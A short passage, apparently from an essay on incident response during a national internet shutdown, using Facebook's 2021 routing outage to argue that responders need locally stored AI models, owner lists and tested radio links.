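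Responders would have to use networks too. On October 4, 2021, Facebook accidentally withdrew its own routes during maintenance and disappeared from the internet for about six hours. Its engineers couldn't fix the problem remotely because their tools ran over the same network. They had to travel to the data centers, where strict security slowed them down further. The outage lasted that long even though Facebook knew roughly what had happened and faced no opponent.

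A national shutdown would put every responder in that position. Investigators could no longer share findings with foreign colleagues or download software updates, and they might lose access to the AI models they use to read logs. Hugging Face's staff could analyze the July attack because they ran an open-weight model on their own machines. Agencies that expect to work through a blackout would also need a trusted model stored locally, along with a local list of server owners and radio or satellite links they have already tested.
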